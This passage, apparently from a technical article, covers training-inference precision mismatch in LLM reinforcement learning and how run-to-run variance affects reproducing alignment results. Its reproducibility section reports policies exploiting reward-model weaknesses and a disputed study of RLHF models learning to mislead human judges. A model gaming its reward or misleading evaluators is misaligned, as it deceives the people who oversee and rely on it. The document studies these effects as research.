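| | Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | Masked importance sampling (MIS) |
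|---|---|---|
| Per token | $\min(w_t,C)$ | $w_t$ if $w_t\le C$, otherwise 0 |
| Per response | $\min(W,C)$ | $W$ if $W\le C$, otherwise 0 |

In GRPO, a separate weight multiplies the usual clipped term to correct for the sampling. The trainer recomputes the probabilities in the policy ratio, so the ratio still starts at 1 and the mismatch doesn't affect clipping. This recomputation requires an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate at about 25% of training compute. They also point out that reweighting still optimizes the trainer's policy, while users get the sampler's.

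### How token errors multiply

Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ at each token by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. The divergences that Ke and colleagues measured would imply a slightly larger value. Over 8,000 tokens, the standard deviation of $\log W$ is $0.02\times\sqrt{8000}\approx1.8$.

Weights must average 1 over the sampler's own responses, so if $\log W$ is normally distributed, its mean is −1.6 and a typical response has a weight of only 0.2. A limit of $C=3$ affects the roughly 7% of responses with weights above 3, which hold 61% of the total weight. Without a limit, a batch of 100 responses is about as informative as four equally weighted ones.

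If the errors were an eighth as large, nearly all weights would lie between 0.6 and 1.5, and the batch would keep about 95% of its information.

### Corrections compared with an exact sampler

A perfect correction should reproduce the results of a run with no mismatch. The VeXact sampler makes such a run possible, which provides a better standard than the usual comparison with other mismatched runs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tested four corrections against this standard in GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B.

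Two of the methods reject a whole response when its accumulated mismatch is too large. One measures the mismatch with $w_t$, which compares the two programs at the same weights. The other uses the passed-on policy ratio, which also includes changes from training. Rejection based on $w_t$ gave higher rewards, probably because the other method also discards responses on which training has legitimately changed the policy.

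The remaining two versions combine rejection based on $w_t$ with token-level TIS at $C=2$. Both tracked the VeXact run closely, and the choice of K1 or K3 for the rejection score made little difference. But they also returned to using recomputed probabilities inside the clip, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token weights.

The rejection threshold was 0.001. The paper defines the score as a sum over tokens, but Ke and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.0007 per token for this model. A sum would therefore exceed the threshold within a few tokens, and the formula as written would reject almost every response. The code presumably uses an average.

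### Caps that depend on confidence

A fixed cap acts mainly on uncertain tokens, whose ratios are the most sensitive to errors in the logits. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which uses the weight

$$\min\big\{w_t,\;1+\lambda(1-p_t)\big\}$$

where $p_t$ is the trainer's probability. With their default of $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99, 2.15 at 0.5 and 3.07 at 0.1. A small floor on $1-p_t$ stops the cap from acting on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities.

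One study compared nine remedies on three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three seeds. IcePop drops tokens whose weight falls outside a fixed interval, KPop drops tokens on which the training and inference programs' probabilities diverge too far, and GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one policy ratio per response.

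| | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Token TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| KPop | 33.50 | 36.22 | 69.06 |
| Response TIS | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| Response MIS | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
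| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS has the highest average for every model, but its lead over IcePop is always less than one point, and the standard deviations between seeds are often that large. The uncorrected runs all finished above their starting scores, so the results compare accuracy but provide little evidence about protection from collapse.

The variations on CIS had much larger effects. When Yu and colleagues raised the smallest weights to at least $(1+p_t)/2$, the first model's average fell from 34.78 to 6.01. Under this rule, a token like LongCat's would get a weight of 0.505 instead of 0.025, which is about twenty times too high. Small weights cause very little of the noise, and they protect the model from tokens that the sampler overproduces. A fixed cap of 1.13, which acted on about as many tokens as CIS, gave an average of 8.88, so the choice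 of which tokens to cap also matters.

Token-level TIS has had mixed results in other studies. It only delayed collapse in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, but it prevented collapse in *Beyond Precision*, where token-level MIS failed. No ranking of these methods seems to hold across models and training recipes.

### Switching both programs to FP16

Qi and colleagues argue that the mismatch is caused by BF16's coarse precision, which reweighting does not fix. To test methods, they had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer each problem in the MATH dataset 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems it solved 20% to 80% of the time. Because the model can already solve each of these problems some of the time, a sound method should bring training accuracy close to 100%. A method passes if its training accuracy settles above a high threshold, such as 95%.

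Each batch had 64 problems with eight responses per problem, and the trainer made four updates per batch. Qi and colleagues ran the test in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat. GRPO here means the Dr. GRPO variant.

| Method in BF16 | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | early collapse |
| GRPO with token TIS | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | later collapse |
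| GSPO | higher than token TIS | stable for longer, but the gradient became NaN after 1,200 steps in VeRL |
| GRPO with response MIS | 95% | stable but slow |

Using FP16 in both programs raised the best training accuracy to 99%. The AIME 2024 score was 39%, compared with 34% for response-level MIS in BF16. In FP16, even the plain policy gradient, with the exact response weight $W$ and no cap, beat every BF16 method.

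The methods ranked clearly in BF16 but performed almost identically in FP16, where GRPO scored slightly lower than the others on AIME 2024 and slightly higher on AIME 2025. The BF16 ranking therefore mostly reflected how well each method tolerates the mismatch. Researchers who compare two methods only in BF16 could mistake this tolerance for a better learning rule.

Before any training, Qi and colleagues had also measured the mismatch over whole responses and found it about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. FP16 numbers are only eight times as finely spaced, but a larger reduction is plausible because the random part of $\log W$ shrinks in proportion to the rounding errors, while its average shift shrinks with their square. Cutting the errors eightfold would therefore reduce the random part 8-fold and the average shift 64-fold.

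Finer precision did not make the untrained model noticeably better at mathematics. It scored 62.35% in BF16, 63.10% in FP16 and 62.42% in FP32 on the AMC 2023 competition, with a budget of 32,000 tokens. The benefit during training therefore probably came from closer agreement between the training and inference programs, not from better answers.

Qi and colleagues then varied the precision of the trainer and the sampler separately. With a BF16 trainer, a more precise sampler kept training stable for longer, and an FP32 sampler prevented collapse, but generation in FP32 took nearly three times as long. Using FP16 in both gave the smallest mismatch and the most stable training, with no loss of speed.

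The advantage of FP16 also appeared outside the test:

- LoRA training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed after about 600 steps in BF16 and stayed stable in FP16.
- OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 only.
- Qwen3-14B-Base learned faster in FP16.
- A mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, was more stable and more accurate in FP16 with all three algorithms tried.

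Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow range of FP16 could cause overflow in extremely large models.

### More precision in the trainer alone

Raising the precision of only one program can hurt training. In April 2026, Hugging Face reported runs of its TRL library on a trivial task that rewards short responses. With an FP32 trainer and a BF16 sampler, training failed at a learning rate of 0.000001. It succeeded when the trainer did its arithmetic in BF16, when the sampler used FP32, or when both used FP16.

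The failure came from clipping. The policy ratio used the sampler's log-probabilities, so the difference in precision could push a token past the clipping limit and remove its gradient before the policy had changed. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. At the third step, when the policy had barely moved, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens with the mismatched formats and 1.0% with matching ones.

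Three further experiments support this explanation. Training succeeded when Hugging Face set the ratio to 1, and also when the ratio's numerator came from an extra BF16 pass through the trainer's model. It also succeeded in the most informative experiment, which kept the precision gap in both the ratio and the gradient but raised the clipping constant $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 10, so that almost no token was clipped. The original failure on this task therefore came from the gradients that clipping removed, since training succeeded even with the distorted weights.

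Hugging Face recommends using FP16 in both the trainer and vLLM, or BF16 arithmetic with FP32 master weights. Turning off clipping adds no overhead, but it removes a safeguard that harder tasks may need. The study used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a task with an obvious solution, so its percentages may not apply to reasoning tasks. It also measured the precision gap by comparing two passes through the trainer's own code, so the measured gap is always zero when the trainer uses BF16, even if vLLM's kernels give different results.

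### Eight-bit samplers

Some developers accept a larger mismatch in return for speed. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs the sampler's large matrix multiplications in FP8, here an 8-bit format with three mantissa bits, in which the next number after 1 is 1.125. The trainer stays in BF16. After every update, the program converts the new weights to FP8 in blocks of 128 by 128, each with its own scaling factor. The output layer keeps its higher precision because its errors directly affect the logits.

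For Qwen3-8B-Base, an FP8 sampler with token-level TIS at $C=2$ closely matched the accuracy and reward of BF16 training. Without TIS, accuracy was noticeably lower. FP8 generation was 10% to 20% faster for this model and 30% to 50% faster for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The runs made only one update per batch, which kept other off-policy effects small. Runs that reuse samples for several updates may need a stronger correction.

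Qiu and colleagues also varied the router's precision in the mixture-of-experts model. The mismatch was largest with an FP8 router, at about 0.004 per token early in training. A BF16 router reduced it, and an FP32 router gave little further improvement.

### Output layers and expert routing

Computing the output layer in FP32, as MiniMax's developers did for their M1 reasoning model, partly fixes the mismatch. It avoids BF16 rounding in the final matrix multiplication, which produces the logits, but the layer's inputs still carry errors from every earlier layer. According to Qi and colleagues, later work found that this change did not prevent collapse. Ke and colleagues addressed some of the earlier layers' errors by aligning where the training and inference programs round inside the network.

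Routing replay reduces the extra disagreement in mixture-of-experts models. The sampler records which experts each token used, and the trainer sends the token to the same experts. In Ma and colleagues' version, the trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to receive gradients. Replay halved the divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B but left the rounding errors that dense models also have.

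It also requires the program to store and transfer the expert choices. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts in each of 48 layers, which makes 384 choices per token. At one byte per choice, a batch of 512 responses of 20,000 tokens each would need about 4 gigabytes.

### Bit-identical programs

If both programs produce the same bits, as VeXact and its trainer do, there is no mismatch to correct. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source run on Qwen3-1.7B in which vLLM's probabilities exactly match those of TorchTitan, a PyTorch training program. Ke and colleagues also cite work by Ashwinee Panda from August 2026, which reports open-source code that eliminates the mismatch when training mixture-of-experts models with public weights.

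Speed has been the main obstacle. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* that using the same reduction order in the trainer and the sampler can reduce training throughput by up to 91%, because neither program can then split its sums to suit its own workload. The two programs cannot share some splits at all. For example, a trainer may divide a long response among GPUs according to its final length, which isn't available to the sampler until generation ends.

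UniMatch lets the training and inference programs keep their own layouts and removes the additions whose order matters. Where possible, each GPU computes complete outputs, which the system then joins together. Elsewhere, it converts partial results to integers before adding them, the same principle as in Achanta's attention kernel. The two programs then give identical results even when they use different numbers of GPUs. A training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified programs.

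Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 300 steps on mathematics problems. With the unmodified programs, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked near step 220 and then fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. Token-level TIS did not prevent the collapse, but the UniMatch run kept improving throughout.

Their measurements also suggest why reweighting is difficult. At the same level of uncertainty, the median mismatch on a token was 65% to 96% as large as the median change from one optimizer step. A ratio that includes the sampler's probability therefore contains nearly as much numerical error as policy change.

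### Smaller learning rates

*Beyond Precision* treats the mismatch as a problem of optimization. Its runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with a learning rate of 0.000001. For the smaller model, accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the mismatch stayed low. A fixed numerical error would not depend on the learning rate, so the paper concludes that training moves the weights into regions where rounding does more harm.

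Such a low rate wastes the early part of a run, when training is still stable. The proposed schedule therefore keeps the full rate at first, then halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The recommended interval is 1.8 times the step number at which response length rises sharply. In both models, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more within a few steps, at about step 110 for the 4B model and step 90 for the 8B model.

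For the 4B model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while an interval of 250 only delayed it. For the 8B model, an interval of 160 worked best. The factor of 1.8 is based on these two models, so it could be quite different for others. The schedule also stabilized a run with token-level MIS that had collapsed without it, and it raised accuracy when combined with TIS.

An appendix gives a theoretical argument for smaller steps. Halving the learning rate halves the expected progress per step but quarters the penalty from gradient noise. It also halves the linear effect of a biased gradient, so that effect stays the same size relative to progress. Since the mismatch biases the gradient, the argument better explains why a smaller rate would help against noise than why it would fix the mismatch.

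The evidence is also harder to interpret because the paper's measure of mismatch adds the differences in log-probability over a whole response. It therefore rises when responses get longer, even if no token's error changes. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing quantities per token. On average, the trainer gives sampled tokens a lower log-probability than the sampler does. This one-sided part was 7% to 10% of the average mismatch during normal training and 51% at the onset of collapse. The mismatch therefore becomes more one-sided, and longer responses are not the whole explanation.

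Lowering the learning rate is not always the remedy. Hugging Face fixed its mismatched FP32 run by raising the rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001, probably because real changes in the policy then became larger than the precision gap. That run had failed to start learning, which is a different problem from that of the *Beyond Precision* runs, which learned well and then collapsed.

### The dispute over the root cause

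Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause, Zhu and colleagues mainly blame differences in how the training and inference programs split their sums, and *Beyond Precision* attributes the problem to the dynamics of optimization. Each explanation is based on a change that prevented collapse. But if collapse requires coarse rounding, different kernels and large updates together, removing any one of them would prevent it, so the success of a single remedy does not show which explanation is right.

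There is strong evidence that low precision alone does not destabilize training. Ke and colleagues' matched runs used BF16 in both the training and inference programs and stayed stable, while Hugging Face made training worse by raising precision in only one of them. Coarse rounding seems to cause harm when the two programs round differently. Higher precision still helps because it shrinks every disagreement between them at once, including those that engineers have not found.

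VeXact and UniMatch provide the clearest tests of whether optimization alone causes collapse. Both removed the mismatch and kept the rest of the training recipe, and the runs that had collapsed became stable. The size of the updates in those recipes was therefore not enough to cause collapse by itself. Optimization may still contribute, since a smaller learning rate might also have stabilized the mismatched runs.

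The best evidence for *Beyond Precision* is a run that used FP16 for both training and inference and still collapsed, much as it had in BF16. The same learning-rate schedule then stabilized it. The collapse contradicts the claim that FP16 is a general fix, but it doesn't show that the mismatch was harmless, because FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it. Qi and colleagues' FP16 runs may have stayed stable because most of their tests used different models and problems.

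The September 2026 study by Yu and colleagues suggests that how much a finer number format helps depends on the model's architecture. In a dense model, where the errors come from ordinary rounding, it corrects most of the mismatch. In a mixture-of-experts model, it makes routing flips rarer but can't prevent them all. This fits their benchmark results, where FP16 scored less than 0.3 points higher than no correction for every model. However, Qi and colleagues saw clear gains from FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model, and none of Yu and colleagues' uncorrected runs collapsed, so their results don't show whether FP16 can prevent collapse.

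A more direct test would repeat the *Beyond Precision* runs at a constant learning rate of 0.000001, using a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. If the runs still collapsed, the mismatch could not be the cause. If they kept improving, the instability would not come from optimization alone, and the learning-rate schedule would be a way to tolerate the mismatch.

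## What this means for reproducing alignment results

Researchers can repeat a training experiment with three different aims. The strictest is to reproduce the weights and sampled text bit for bit. A weaker aim is to get the same score, within the normal variation between reruns of the same recipe. The third, which most readers of a paper care about, is to reach the same conclusion, for example that one method makes models more honest than another.

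| Aim | What threatens it |
|---|---|
| Same bits | Any change in reduction order, for example from a different GPU type, micro-batch size or software version |
| Same score within noise | Errors in masks, divisors or truncation that change the objective, and differences in evaluation code |
| Same conclusion | Errors that affect only one of the methods, too few runs, and results that hold only for some models or number formats |

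Rounding can always prevent a bit-for-bit match, but its effect on the score depends on how much training amplifies it. If scores vary widely between runs, matching a score within that noise is easy and means little. In Feng and colleagues' 20 runs of one recipe, failure disclosure ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, so almost any new result would count as a successful reproduction.

A conclusion can still hold when the scores behind it don't reproduce. If an error lowers the scores of two methods by five points each, their ranking stays the same. Exact repetition can also reproduce a misleading conclusion. A bit-exact BF16 replay would always reproduce the algorithm rankings that disappear in FP16.

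Some conclusions don't carry over to other models or tasks, for reasons unrelated to bugs or rounding. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu et al., 2026) found that many counterintuitive results in reinforcement learning for language models appear only when the model is already well matched to the task.

Evaluation code can change a score even when the weights are identical. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7 on a knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. The paper also regrades saved outputs from several benchmarks. Changing only the scoring rule moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points and sometimes reversed the ranking of two models.

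### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the average scores of two methods differ by $\delta$, and the runs of each method have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $n$ runs per method, the measured difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured value exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

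$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table applies this formula to a difference of 0.10, using the standard deviations that Feng and colleagues measured across reruns.

| Model and task | Failure disclosure: $\sigma$, runs per method | Solve rate: $\sigma$, runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.185, 54 | 0.047, 4 |
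| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 0.255, 103 | 0.034, 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 0.349, 192 | 0.044, 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 0.281, 124 | 0.122, 24 |

An experiment large enough to compare solve rates can therefore be far too small to compare disclosure. With three runs per method, a comparison using the first recipe could reliably detect only differences in disclosure of about 0.42 or more.

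The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs when few are needed, because it treats $\sigma$ as known. A t-test, which estimates $\sigma$ from the same runs, needs five runs per method instead of four in the first row. The larger numbers are also uncertain. A standard deviation of 0.185 estimated from twenty runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.27, so the required number of runs is between about 30 and 115.

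*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains the calculation for reinforcement learning and warns that a test's error rates can be wrong when the data violate its assumptions. That warning applies here because disclosure rates must lie between 0 and 1, and some of the 7B runs ended at exactly 0.

Sampling more responses from each finished model would hardly help, because the sampling error of about 0.03 accounts for less than 3% of the variance in disclosure between the 1.5B runs. Using the same seeds for both methods helps only if runs with the same seed end up with similar scores, and even a change of micro-batch size can make their scores differ.

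### Papers with one run per method

If disclosure rate has a standard deviation of 0.185 across runs of the same recipe, two such runs have a 70% chance of differing by more than 0.10. If one method is better by 0.10, a comparison of single runs ranks it below the other 35% of the time. For solve rate, with a standard deviation of 0.047, these chances are 13% and 7%. These figures assume normally distributed scores. A gap between two single runs would have to exceed about 0.51 for disclosure, or 0.13 for solve rate, to be significant at the 5% level. One run per method isn't enough to estimate the standard deviation needed for this check.

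*What Broke & Why* argues that reinforcement learning for language models is repeating an earlier reproducibility crisis in deep reinforcement learning, with papers presenting single-seed numbers and the best score in a run as established results. But some pipelines are stable. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. The runs differed in which training step was exported, and one also used a different learning rate. Scores on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, which the paper attributes mostly to sampling noise in the evaluation. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the result fits Feng and colleagues' finding that performance on the rewarded task is usually more repeatable than other behaviour.

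A single run per method can be reasonable evidence for a large gain in a score that training directly optimizes, especially if earlier work has measured how much runs vary. It is very weak evidence for a modest change in honesty, refusal or another behaviour that the reward does not constrain.

Too few runs can also hide real differences. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared PPO implementations on Atari games. In Atlantis, two libraries averaged about 881,000 and 946,000 points over five runs, and a third averaged 2,088,000, a clearly significant difference. In BankHeist, the averages were 700, 1,124 and 1,003, differences that were not significant. With only five runs, that result doesn't establish that the implementations are equivalent.

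### Reproductions in which implementation mattered

RLHF was already difficult to reproduce before language models were trained on their own solutions to math problems. Huang and colleagues wrote a new pipeline to reproduce a 2020 experiment in which OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and one learning rate for all training stages, whereas OpenAI had tuned each stage separately. They also had to infer some steps from OpenAI's code and released model. For example, OpenAI's paper gave the wrong formula for initializing the reward model's output layer, and Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to summaries without an end-of-text token.

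As in the original work, larger models wrote better summaries, and GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred those of the best 6.9B model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. However, two of the four 1B runs won less than 20% of comparisons, even though they scored higher than the others on the objective they were trained to maximize. Their policies had drifted far from the starting model and wrote strings of words without spaces. The code was the same for every seed, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. The policies exploited weaknesses in their reward models, and whether this happened depended on the seed. Rounding seems to have mattered little, since switching between left and right padding changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

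Huang and colleagues also compared DPO with ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs in the same order. DPO's implied reward predicted human preferences less accurately at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. This consistency is much stronger evidence than a similar gap between two single runs. The two training methods are therefore not interchangeable in practice, despite the reward formula from which DPO starts.

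The second case is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2025), which reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people but no better at the task. In one of its tasks, a model reads a long story, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) first reproduced the reported pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then found that their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was correct.

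Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the other changes but truncated or withheld the story as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance. Missing information therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn the task.

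The two faults don't fully explain the misleading behaviour. In the last experiment, the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy was gone even though both faults were back. The new model or the new prompt must account for part of the change, unless it was chance variation between runs. This contradicts the post's summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the two faults. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the original settings and did not repeat the human study.

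The two teams disagree about whether the cause was a bug, but it was certainly not rounding. The original team replies in the LessWrong version of the post that truncation is common in reinforcement-learning software and that withholding the story imitates human judges who lack the time to read it. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its results as a consequence of standard RLHF. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that RLHF can produce persuasive wrong answers when neither the policy nor the judge has enough information. It does not refute the general concern about deception, which Chandna and colleagues share.

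*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) gives the clearest comparison of libraries on one recipe. Several papers had claimed that mixing supervised and reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. Two of the mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, ran in verl, but their supervised baselines ran in other libraries, OpenRLHF for LUFFY and Llama-Factory for ReLIFT. Limozin and colleagues ran the same supervised fine-tuning in OpenRLHF and verl and traced the difference between the two to two bugs.

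DeepSpeed, which OpenRLHF uses for distributed training, can keep the optimizer's data in CPU memory instead of on the GPU. With that option on, it added up the micro-batch gradients correctly on the GPU but passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimizer. OpenRLHF also averaged the averages of unequal parts of a batch, the error that Unsloth had publicized. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six benchmarks, with standard deviations from three seeds.

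| Supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| OpenRLHF, optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The corrected baseline reversed the claim for mathematics. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 over six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. Outside mathematics, one mixed method, SRFT, still led by 62.5 to 59.9.

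Some of the reversal came from training settings rather than bugs. SRFT's baseline had a learning rate ten times lower and differed in other settings. With better settings, that baseline improved from 48.3 to 53.8, and SRFT's lead over it shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. The new comparison has weaknesses, because Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the mixed methods, once each, and took the other scores from the papers. But the effect of the optimizer bug is large compared with the variation between seeds, and the close match between the repaired program and verl is convincing evidence that they found the main causes.

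### A test procedure

The first four tests below need only one batch, not a full training run. They should use fixed weights, responses and advantages, with dropout off.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Print the inputs of the policy and the reward model as text | Complete prompts and responses, with enough information to do the task | Truncation or a wrong mask |
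| Compare the gradient with that of a simple FP32 program | A gap of a few percent in BF16, and far below 0.01% when both programs use FP32 | A different objective |
| Split the batch into different micro-batches | The same gradient in FP32, apart from tiny rounding differences | A local divisor, or lost gradients |
| Add padding, or switch its side | The same log-probabilities and gradient in FP32, to several digits | A wrong mask or wrong position numbers |
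| Repeat a short run in the same configuration | Identical text and weights | Atomic additions, changing batch shapes or an uncontrolled seed |
| Train with several seeds in several configurations | Similar averages for each configuration | A hidden change of objective, or a rounding error that consistently favours one outcome |

The FP32 program for the second test should be as simple as possible, processing one response at a time without padding or fused kernels. The gap is $\lVert g-g_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert/\lVert g_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert$, where $g$ is the gradient under test and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. Feng and colleagues compared two splits and found a relative difference of 0.019 between updates, which is a reasonable guide to how large a gap BF16 rounding can cause. FP32 has 16 more mantissa bits than BF16, so a gap caused by rounding should be several orders of magnitude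 smaller in FP32. The exact threshold depends on the model, and some GPUs use a faster, less precise mode for FP32 multiplication unless the user disables it.

The test has to measure the gradient that reaches the optimizer. DeepSpeed's gradients on the GPU were correct, so checking those would have missed the bug. After the first step from a fresh start, Adam's moving average of the gradient is $m_1=(1-\beta_1)g_1$, so dividing it by $1-\beta_1$ (0.1 by default) recovers the gradient the optimizer received. With four micro-batches, DeepSpeed's optimizer would have received the gradient of only a quarter of the batch, an error far larger than rounding.

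Printing the inputs would have revealed the truncated stories, but comparing gradients would not, because both programs would have computed the correct gradient for the wrong text. For DPO, the first loss should also be ln 2. For reinforcement learning, the log should include the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities for the same tokens.

The training may still be correct if a repeated run is not identical. But researchers then can't attribute a later divergence to a deliberate change, because the runs might have diverged without it.

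The last test takes a lot of compute. A useful version might use five seeds in each of four configurations, or 20 training runs. With a standard deviation of 0.185, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.083. If configuration had no effect, the averages of any two configurations would usually differ by less than about 0.23, so only a very large effect would be visible. The same 20 runs would also give an estimate of the total variation that another laboratory should expect.

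### What a paper should report

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies that describe misaligned models in human terms need stronger evidence to support safety decisions. Better records would make that evidence easier to check, and most of them cost almost nothing compared with training. A paper that compares alignment methods should report:

- the score of every training run, the number of runs that crashed or were stopped, and the standard deviation between runs, separately from the sampling error of the evaluation
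- the rule for choosing a checkpoint, fixed before looking at the test scores
- the important behaviours that the reward leaves out, measured on the same runs as the task score
- the loss as coded, including its divisor, the placement and estimator of any KL penalty, and the source of the probabilities in the policy ratio
- the micro-batch size, the number and type of GPUs, the software versions, and the number format of the weights, the arithmetic and the sampler
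- the length limits and the share of examples that they truncate
- the treatment of responses that the checker could not score
- the sampled outputs and the scoring code, so that others can apply a different rule.

Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories and found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped attempts next to the main score. How a library handles failures also affects training. When a reward function crashes, Verifiers, one of the libraries they examined, records a reward of zero, while TRL marks the reward as missing before it computes the advantages. Suppose three of four responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reward function crashes on the fourth. Counting the crash as zero gives a group mean of 0.5, and leaving it out gives 0.67, so the advantage of a correct response is 0.5 or 0.33 before any scaling.

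*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) illustrates several of these practices. It provides each seed's score, the configuration records, and scripts that rebuild its tables. For 37 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, it averages the scores at two fixed steps, 239 and 259, instead of picking the best checkpoint. It also notes that its error bars cover variation between seeds on the same 90 problems, but not variation from the choice of problems.

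A comparison with an earlier method benefits most from a baseline trained in the same library as the new method, and ideally in a second library too. Three seeds in each library were enough to expose the 5.7-point error that Limozin and colleagues found, but detecting a subtle change in behaviour would require many more.

### The case for and against bit-exact training

Bit-exact training lets a researcher change one setting and know that any difference in the results comes from that change. It also lets an outside auditor confirm that published code and data produced a published model. If the sampler and the trainer also match each other exactly, training can improve. In vLLM's test, the run with matching programs reached a higher reward in fewer steps than the run without them.

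The main practical objection to determinism is that it makes runs slower. Qi and colleagues call the efficiency loss of deterministic inference significant. If each deterministic run takes 20% more GPU time, the time needed for 54 ordinary runs is enough for only 45 deterministic ones. This objection is weakening, since UniMatch added at most 4% to the time of a training step. But few laboratories have such a system, and results are usually no longer guaranteed to be bit-identical when the GPU type or software version changes.

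More seriously, exact repetition can hide fragility. Suppose a team trains with five seeds, publishes only the best run and releases code that reproduces it bit for bit. If disclosure rates had the mean of 0.628 and standard deviation of 0.185 that Feng and colleagues found, the published rate would average about 0.84. Anyone with the same hardware could reproduce that rate, but a new seed would typically give one about 0.2 lower. Feng and colleagues' runs on two GPU types showed that changing the GPU can also be enough to lose the result.

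Replaying a training run exactly adds no evidence that a method works, because a hundred identical runs are still a sample of one. Deterministic execution is still useful for finding bugs and isolating causes. Researchers can then vary the seed and configuration to measure how well the method works. If the budget for comparing methods doesn't cover both, more varied runs are the better use of it.

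A developer who plans to deploy one particular model can test its finished weights directly, so the training doesn't need to be repeatable. But the test results apply only to those weights. If the developer retrains the model with the same recipe on newer hardware, they need to test its safety-relevant behaviour again, even if its task score has not changed.
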